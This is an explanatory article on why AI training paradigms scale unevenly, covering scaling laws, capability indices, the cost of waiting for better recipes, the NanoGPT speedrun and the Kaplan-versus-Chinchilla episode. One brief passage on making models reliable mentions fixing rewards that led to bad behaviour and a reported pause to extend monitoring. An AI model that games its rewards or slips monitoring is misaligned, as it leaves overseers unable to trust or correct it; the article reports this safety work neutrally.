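# Why new AI training paradigms scale unevenly and when they become too unwieldy to deploy

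## What it means to scale a training paradigm

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. A *training paradigm* is a general way of giving such a model its abilities. One paradigm trains the model to predict the next word across a large part of the internet, and another rewards it for solving problems with checkable answers. Scaling a paradigm means putting more computing power, and usually more data, into it. A *recipe* is the set of detailed choices developers make to carry out a paradigm, such as which data and settings to use and how to order the stages. *Refinement* means improving a recipe until it runs reliably and cheaply at a given scale.

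Scaling has driven much of the progress in AI since the late 2010s, but the pace of scaling has been very irregular. New training paradigms have started small, grown fast, and then slowed, and developers have more than once followed a very large model with a smaller one.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network stores what it has learned in its *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts little by little. Text enters and leaves the network as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. A *dense* model uses every parameter to process every token. Many current models instead divide most of their parameters into groups called *experts* and use only a few groups per token, so they have both a total and an active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gives 1.6 trillion total parameters for the model V4-Pro, with 49 billion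 active for each token.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, of which two go to making the prediction and four to working out how each parameter should change. A dense model with 32 billion parameters trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP.

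Running a trained model also takes compute, called *inference compute*. Developers use it every time someone asks the model a question, whereas they train the model only once. The rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter per token, so inference compute grows with both the size of the model and the length of its output. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly twenty times as much compute per question as an equally large model that answers in 500 tokens.

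### The stages of training

Few developers publish the whole path from raw text to finished model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each stage for the 32-billion-parameter version.

*Pretraining* comes first. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Olmo 3 was trained this way on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Two shorter runs of 100 billion tokens each followed, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, the other towards long documents. The result is a *base model*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes it as having knowledge without behaviour, because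 a base model given a question may well continue with more questions, as lists of questions on the web do.

All later training is *post-training*, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, this stage updates all the parameters and skews the model's predictions towards following instructions.

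Imitation works less well for qualities such as politeness, tone or creativity because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it is hard to write down a single correct response. People can still say which of two answers they prefer. Learning from human preferences uses many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer. The difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a person would choose. Developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization, which takes less compute, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

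*Reasoning training* replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model writes a long chain of thought and a final answer to, say, a mathematics problem. A program compares the answer with the known solution, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* points out that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. Problems that the model always solves are nearly useless too, and the Olmo developers filtered out prompts with too high a success rate. The method therefore needs a base model that is already good enough to succeed sometimes, and a supply of problems at the edge of its ability.

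Recipes differ in which stages they include. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, but Ettinger and colleagues kept it and found gains at every stage. On their cluster of 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), pretraining and its two extensions took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. That ratio comes from one mid-sized model and doesn't show how the largest laboratories divide their compute, since some use a far larger share for reinforcement learning.

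### Why each tenfold increase buys less

When developers keep the recipe fixed and add compute, the errors of a pretrained model fall along a smooth curve. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. In its simplest form:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. The floor is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The constant and the exponent depend on the recipe, and researchers estimate them by training a series of smaller models and fitting the curve to their losses.

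A made-up example has a floor of 1.5, a constant of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.1, with compute measured in multiples of the first run.

| Compute | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.500 | – |
| 10 | 2.294 | 0.206 |
| 100 | 2.131 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 2.001 | 0.130 |
| 10,000 | 1.898 | 0.103 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of what is left above the floor. The first increase takes nine extra units of compute and the last takes 9,000, yet the last removes half as much. Developers still made such increases for years. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article from the AI news site Transformer, puts each early GPT model at roughly a hundred times the size of its predecessor.

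In the same formula, suppose refining the recipe lowers the constant from 1.0 to 0.79. The new recipe then needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same loss as the old one, at any scale. Improving the exponent would help even more, because the benefit grows with scale.

Diminishing returns in loss do not necessarily mean diminishing returns in usefulness. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that nobody at the company knows where the floor on loss lies. He expects progress to look slower near it, with each small gain corresponding to a larger leap in intelligence. The formula cannot show whether he is right, because it relates compute to prediction error and not to what people can do with the model. Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, which usually plot task scores instead of loss.

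### Two yardsticks: pretraining loss and the capabilities index

*Pretraining loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. OpenAI calls this log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

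The number means little without the test text and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), counts this among the main obstacles to comparing companies. Microsoft could place one of its base models on OpenAI's scale only because it uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same private test set. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes the effect of the tokenizer, but not of the test text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares base models this way. The new model, with at most 16 billion active parameters, predicted every held-out test set better than V4-Pro, which has 49 billion, so loss depends on the quality of the training recipe as well as the size of the run.

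A *capabilities index* starts from the other end, with what finished models can do. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are poor for long comparisons, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near 100% on the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced a way to join many of them into one scale, and the research group Epoch AI maintains the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method comes from educational testing, where students may have sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which the fit chooses so that the following formula matches the observed scores as well as possible:

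expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the shallower one and 72% on the steeper one. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Epoch AI's list of leading models, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162. Anthropic has an internal version of the index, the AECI.

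Epoch AI treats a ten-point difference as equally large anywhere on the scale, at least in theory. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It argues that the spacing, as with IQ, comes from the statistical model's assumptions, and that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks. Epoch AI itself warns that developers can also train towards benchmarks. The essay's objection weakens claims about rates of progress more than it weakens the ranking of two models that lie far apart.

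Developers measure loss on the base model, before post-training, so a paradigm can stall on either loss or the index while models improve quickly on the other. OpenAI concedes in its post that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability without lowering perplexity. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same point with OpenAI's own models. He said GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3 but also a lower AECI.

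### Two meanings of "uneven"

Uneven AI progress can mean that one paradigm is growing faster than another. A young paradigm can grow faster simply because it starts with less compute. If reinforcement learning starts at a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining, developers can increase it a hundredfold while total compute roughly doubles. Another hundredfold increase would require a far larger budget. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a recent acceleration in AI abilities came from this kind of catching up, and that the gain may be one-time.

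Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models emerged. But the cause is hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. One of its four measures, based on coding tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

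A single paradigm can also scale unevenly, stalling and speeding up over time. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's loss figures, the company's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly. Catching up from a small base cannot explain this, because pretraining was already the largest item in the budget. The explanation must be in the recipe, the data, the hardware or the measurement.

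### When a model is unwieldy

A model is *unwieldy* if it costs more to run, to experiment on or to make reliable than its added usefulness justifies at the time. An unwieldy model can become practical a year later, with no change in its abilities, if chips get cheaper or the recipe improves.

Serving cost is the most visible of these burdens. The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token takes, the total number determines how much fast memory the chips need, and the cost grows with the length of the answers. Developers can reduce this cost through *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the large one's outputs, but some avoid it. Microsoft AI (2026), describing its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, argues that imitated intelligence is quicker to acquire but harder to steer.

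Experiments can use more computing than the final training run, though users never see them. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that 82% of the computing time behind Olmo 3 went into trial runs, failed runs and comparisons of settings. The share was about 69% for pretraining and over 91% for every post-training stage. Olmo 3 is small by commercial standards, but the paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10–23% of research computing budgets at three major companies. A very large model needs more computing for each experiment and leaves fewer chips for other work. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a 10^27 FLOP run in early 2025 would have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company needed them to serve users and run other experiments.

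Reasoning training links this burden to serving cost, because the model must generate attempts before they can be graded, so a model that is slow to serve is also slow to improve by this method. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training the reasoning version took 17 times as much energy as post-training the version that answers directly, and 87% of the reasoning version's energy went into generating attempts. The chips that update the parameters sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for text.

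Developers try to avoid the expense by testing on small models first. The Olmo team, for example, worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the larger model. But small-model tests miss some faults. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, Dwarkesh Patel relays an account that, early in GPT-4's training, a coarse number format rounded away small additions to large sums. The person he spoke to expected new faults of this kind to keep emerging at larger scales. The account is second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible because a rounding error that is harmless in a short sum can ruin a long one.

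Making a model behave reliably is the hardest part of scaling to estimate. It includes finding where the model fails, fixing the rewards that led to bad behaviour, and building the monitoring people need to use it safely. Much of this work requires time more than chips. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, while it secured its training environments and extended its monitoring.

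## The argument for refining a method before scaling it

A developer with a promising new training method can put a great deal of compute into it at once, or can first spend time improving the recipe at modest scale. The case for improving it first runs in five steps:

1. A new method starts with little compute, so its first few multiplications are cheap.
2. Its early recipe is poor, and some of the faults show only at larger scale.
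3. Finding those faults takes experiments, which cost more as the model grows.
4. A better recipe pays off in every later run.
5. A developer who scales first can therefore waste compute and end up with a model that is not worth running.

Scaling a new training method is cheap at first because of the catching-up effect described earlier, as GPT-4.5's costs illustrate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses rough costs of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining and $2 million for its post-training. Two tenfold increases in post-training spending would raise the total from $202 million to $400 million. A third would raise it to $2.2 billion, so a poor post-training method does limited financial damage until that third increase.

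However, if a fault appears only in large models, work on small ones won't reveal it, so a developer can't finish refining a method before scaling it. The argument therefore supports at most scaling in stages, with enough testing at each size to justify the next. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI was partway through such a process in 2025, and that its reasoning methods were not yet mature enough for a model of GPT-4.5's size.

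The claim that an improved recipe helps repeatedly is better supported. Researchers define *effective compute* as training compute multiplied by the recipe's efficiency gain. Doubling the efficiency doubles the effective compute of every later run, whereas doubling the chips for one run helps only that run. But most research compute goes into experiments rather than final runs, so, as Epoch AI points out, a competitor who learns what worked can get the same results with far less compute.

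### What a year's wait would save

Suppose a training run costs $300 million today, and better recipes cut the cost of reaching the same result by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the run costs:

$300 million / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates *g* at about six, so a developer who waits a year pays about $50 million. The older estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is about three, which raises the cost to $100 million. Some other published estimates are lower, and some are higher.

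| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost after a year | Saved in the year | Saved in the first month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold | $188 million | $112 million | $12 million |
| Threefold | $100 million | $200 million | $26 million |
| Sixfold | $50 million | $250 million | $42 million |
| Tenfold | $30 million | $270 million | $52 million |
| Sixtyfold | $5 million | $295 million | $87 million |

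Cheaper chips reduce the cost a little further. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that each dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute as it did the year before, which would lower the $50 million to $37 million after a year.

By waiting, the developer gives up a year of using the model and a year of learning from it. If those are worth a combined $225 million, waiting saves money overall at a sixfold gain but loses money at a threefold gain. If they are worth $500 million, waiting loses money at every rate in the table, because the saving cannot exceed the price of the run. So for a model that many people would pay for, the value of the lost year matters more than the exact rate of progress.

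Shorter delays are easier to defend. A developer should wait as long as waiting another month saves more than having the model for that month is worth. If having the model for a month is worth $30 million, it should wait about three months at the sixfold rate and not at all at the threefold rate.

A developer could also keep the budget fixed and use the year to get a better model. At a sixfold gain, $300 million next year buys what $1.8 billion would buy now. With the exponent of 0.1 from the earlier scaling-law example, that would remove about 16% of the loss above the floor, or 10% at a threefold gain. But this argument applies equally well the following year, so a developer who always followed it would never train anything.

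Redwood Research points out that fast progress also makes long training runs less attractive, because a run may not be able to use improvements that arrive after it starts. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a six-month run ends with a recipe about 2.4 times less efficient than the newest one.

### Why the estimates of efficiency disagree

The sixfold figure comes from a simple model of capability:

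capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here *k* is the benefit from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated *k* from three families of Meta's open Llama language models, because each family used one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This estimate is sensitive to *k*, which varies between families. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 alone a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

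The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It measures how quickly the least compute needed for a given benchmark score has fallen, and gets 16-fold or 60-fold a year depending on how the results are averaged. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

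At the other end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the switch to transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, come to less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. The essay attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to tuning for particular hardware. Such tuning has a limit, because a chip can't be more than fully used. The essay's author has never trained a language model, but the distinction is useful because a developer who waits can benefit from only some kinds of improvement.

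Distillation is the clearest example. It reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but as Epoch AI notes, it doesn't let a developer reach a new level with the same compute. Someone has to train a larger model first. If every developer waited to scale, the part of the yearly saving that comes from copying larger models would disappear.

### Refinement at small scale: the NanoGPT speedrun

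The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Contestants must use eight H100 GPUs and train until the loss on a fixed sample of web text reaches 3.28, but they may change the rest of the recipe. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

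Much of this work was routine. METR classified each record by how hard the idea behind it was to find, and shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21 out of the 31. One record came from upgrading a software library and another from lowering a single setting from 30 to 15. An AI agent noticed that the code had been ignoring one setting for months. But the contest also produced Muon, a new *optimizer*, meaning the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it.

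A 31-fold speed-up in 22 months averages about 6.5-fold a year, but the pace was uneven. In the first 20 records, contestants mostly used or adapted published techniques. From January 2025 to April 2026, training time fell by 57%, a speed-up of roughly twofold a year. Researchers refining a new paradigm may have less published work to borrow from, so the contest's early pace is a poor guide to how fast they would improve it.

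METR also estimated what this work costs. Two prolific contributors said they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or 14 hours per percentage point. METR then had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and raised the estimates by 58% because the model's figures for those six were too low. This gave about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. A 1% gain had cost about $200 in the early records, when there were good ideas to copy.

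The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. They spent little on computing, around $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. The cost of each further 1% reduction in training time stayed surprisingly steady as that time fell from three minutes to one and a half, although METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The dollar figure is very rough because it leaves out the work behind any published papers the contributors drew on.

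On a $300 million training run, a 1% gain is worth $3 million, more than a thousand times what such a gain costs in the speedrun. Refinement would be well worth the money if gains carried over from small models to large ones, but checking whether they do can be expensive. A speedrun entry takes under two minutes to test, but METR warns that a change to the pretraining of a frontier model may not show its true effect until the developer has spent millions of dollars. A $2 million test would use up most of the value of a 1% gain, so developers have good reason to test many changes together.

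### Gains that grow with scale

Small experiments have a good record of producing ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/25,000 of the 10^24 needed for a model like Olmo 3. These figures exclude unpublished failures and much of the later work of checking that ideas work in larger models. Barnett also found that the compute used to develop new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

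But a small experiment can badly misjudge how much an idea is worth. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as compute^(−a) under an old recipe and as compute^(−b) under a new one, where *b* is larger. The efficiency gain from switching then grows in proportion to:

compute^(1 − a/b)

If *a* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.1, every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.5.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found this pattern by training small transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 compute levels gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

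Gundlach and colleagues attribute another 3.7-fold gain to a 2022 correction in how developers divided compute between model size and data, and only 2.6-fold to everything else they counted. The smaller changes also overlapped. In small models, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined changes delivered 7.9-fold.

A developer who had scaled LSTMs to 2023 levels would have wasted more than 99% of the compute, and the waste would have grown with further scaling. The more a developer plans to scale, the more it's worth first finding changes whose benefits grow with scale.

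Refining a method before scaling it can also mislead, because the most valuable changes can look modest in small models. Gundlach and colleagues allow that some might even hurt a small model and help a large one. A team that tested only at small scale would discard those changes. The reverse mistake is common too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Epoch AI adds that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, in which case years of refining it there would have achieved little.

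The case for waiting is also weaker if the yearly gains come largely from using a few old discoveries at ever larger scale, because a developer who stays small will not receive them. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 3,360-fold for the largest runs but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. The yearly rate also depends on the baseline. By their estimate, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. A developer who already uses mixture-of-experts transformers therefore gains nothing from that trend by waiting.

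These multiples are less certain than the general pattern. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond that. The study also included no experiments on data. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. A developer who waited would still get gains of that kind.

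### Rivals and the bitter lesson

Competition makes any delay more damaging. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year for a larger GPT-5 but was under intense pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025. It chose a model with less pretraining and more reasoning training. Competition therefore favoured the method whose compute could still be multiplied at low cost, not simply the biggest possible run.

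The computer scientist Rich Sutton raised a more general objection in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human insight. In chess, massive search beat programs based on how people understand the game, and much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in human knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling search and learning.

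"The Bitter Lesson" argues against building knowledge of particular subjects, such as chess strategy or the human vocal tract, into AI systems, not against refinement in general. The transformer contains no such knowledge, and it let developers make better use of more compute. Sutton also complains that researchers work as if the available computing power were constant, and this criticism does apply to some refinement. The NanoGPT speedrun fixes both the hardware and the target, which rewards tricks that work only at that size. Muon has proved useful in far larger models, but many of the contest's smaller adjustments may never prove useful there.

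## Language models that were too large for their data, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between a language model's size and its data. The rule came from small experiments and was wrong for large models. For about two years, several of the biggest laboratories built models with too many parameters and too little training text.

### The advice to favour size

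With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. The trade-off follows from the six-operations rule of thumb given earlier:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

If training compute C (in FLOP) stays the same, doubling the number of parameters N halves the number of training tokens D.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to find the size that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. They found that the best size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, and they wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." By these exponents, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much text.

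"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also predicted that its rule for dividing compute between model size and training text would eventually fail. The rule added text so slowly as compute grew that the predicted loss would fall below what that much text could support. The paper put this point at roughly 10^24 FLOP, within a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which was trained with about a third of that compute.

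*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, cites Kaplan's analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. DeepMind then trained Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, on the same number of tokens. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind had about 2.35 trillion tokens of text available and used 12.8% of them. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained an even larger model, Megatron-Turing NLG.

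| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Kaplan's formula gives roughly 300 billion tokens for GPT-3's compute and still less than 400 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG's, which fits the amounts the models' developers chose.

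The models' size made them difficult to train and serve. During training, a single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG took up 280 GPUs (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*). To fit Gopher in its chips' memory, DeepMind had to recompute many intermediate results, which added about a third to the computation. DeepMind tried to make its models cheaper to serve by distilling them and removing parameters, but had little success.

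### Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the rule on a larger scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which one had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
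- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss first fell and then rose as the models grew, so each budget had a visible best size.
- They fitted a formula for loss in terms of N and D to all the runs.

The three estimates of the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and training data should therefore each grow roughly threefold when compute grows tenfold. At Gopher's scale, the best ratio was about 20 training tokens per parameter.

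Hoffmann and colleagues then compared the two rules directly, using 10^21 FLOP to train each model. Kaplan's rule gave a size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs gave about 2.8 billion. They trained both models, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

The larger test was Chinchilla, which used about as much training compute as Gopher. The formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, but DeepMind's more detailed counts for Gopher range from 5.8 to 6.3 × 10^23. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied set of tasks, it scored 65.1% against 54.4%. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so serving it took about a quarter of the memory and computation.

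Some of the improvement came from two other changes DeepMind had made, which were using a different optimizer and storing the parameters more precisely. Both helped in tests on smaller models. The comparison at 10^21 FLOP is cleaner evidence for the new rule, though it involved much smaller models.

The fitted formula gives an idea of how much compute the old rule wasted. With the corrected values from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Epoch AI researchers, it is:

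loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The first term is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, the second is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. For Gopher the second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.13, whereas for Chinchilla both are about 0.08. By this formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and text could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute. The share of compute wasted grew as developers followed the rule further, from about 40% for GPT-3 to 50% for Gopher and 66% for Megatron-Turing NLG. These percentages are rough because the developers used different text and the formula was fitted to DeepMind's.

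### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from Kaplan's because of the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, even when judging much shorter runs. Two papers from 2024 found that other details mattered more, though the guess was reasonable.

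Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, imitated Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it step by step, using over 900 training runs. Kaplan's uncorrected exponent was 0.88, and 0.73 was his team's figure after adjusting for *batch size*, the amount of text processed in each training step. On one of their two datasets, Porian and colleagues got these results:

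| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the final layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

The final layer converts the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Leaving out this layer understated the computation by about 10% in the larger test models and about 90% in the smallest.

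The *warmup* is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team made it 3,000 steps long for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. This was longer than some small models should have trained in total, so they needed extra text to finish it. The need for data therefore started high and seemed to grow slowly, which made a larger model look like the better use of extra compute. The batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred steps.

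Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers the model can process. These make up a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a big one, so Kaplan's parameter count grew faster than the full count. Pearce and Song trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out.

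The papers differ on how much counting matters, partly because Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88. Both teams found that the learning-rate schedule explained little.

All these faults shrink as models grow, so they did little direct harm to GPT-3 or Gopher. But they distorted the small experiments, and developers extrapolated the distorted trend to larger models, which multiplied the error. If two rules agree at some starting size, an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 makes a model 1.7 times too large after a tenfold increase in compute and about eight times too large after a 10,000-fold increase.

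This episode also supports refining a method before scaling it up, because the correction took little compute. Porian and colleagues used about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP for their tuning and one of their scaling experiments combined, less than a thousandth of the compute used for Gopher. However, they had the advantage of knowing which answer they were trying to explain.

The corrected rule has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data and found that the main results held despite sizeable errors. But 20 tokens per parameter is not always the best ratio. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of about 10 to 12 on two other collections of web text.

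### Training beyond the Chinchilla ratio

Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of serving. A developer who expects many users can lower the combined cost of training and serving by training a smaller model for longer. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives the example of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, released in 2025 and trained on 6 trillion tokens. That is about 860 tokens per parameter, more than 40 times Chinchilla's ratio.

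By the corrected formula, a model of 26 billion parameters could reach the same loss with about 500 billion tokens and 30% of the training compute. But it would need nearly four times as much computation to serve each token. The smaller model therefore uses less computation in total after serving about 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. This is a rough estimate, since the smaller model's 6 trillion training tokens are far beyond the range of Hoffmann's experiments.

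Long training is now normal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compares 257 base models and finds a median of 1,040 training tokens per parameter for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), long training is also worthwhile when a system generates many answers to each question, because each extra answer adds to the serving cost.

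### What the oversized models taught

These models were arguably worth building anyway, because the field learned a lot from them. The argument is strongest for GPT-3, which could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without additional training. OpenAI found that larger models tended to benefit more from such examples, and that loss kept falling predictably over a further hundredfold increase in compute.

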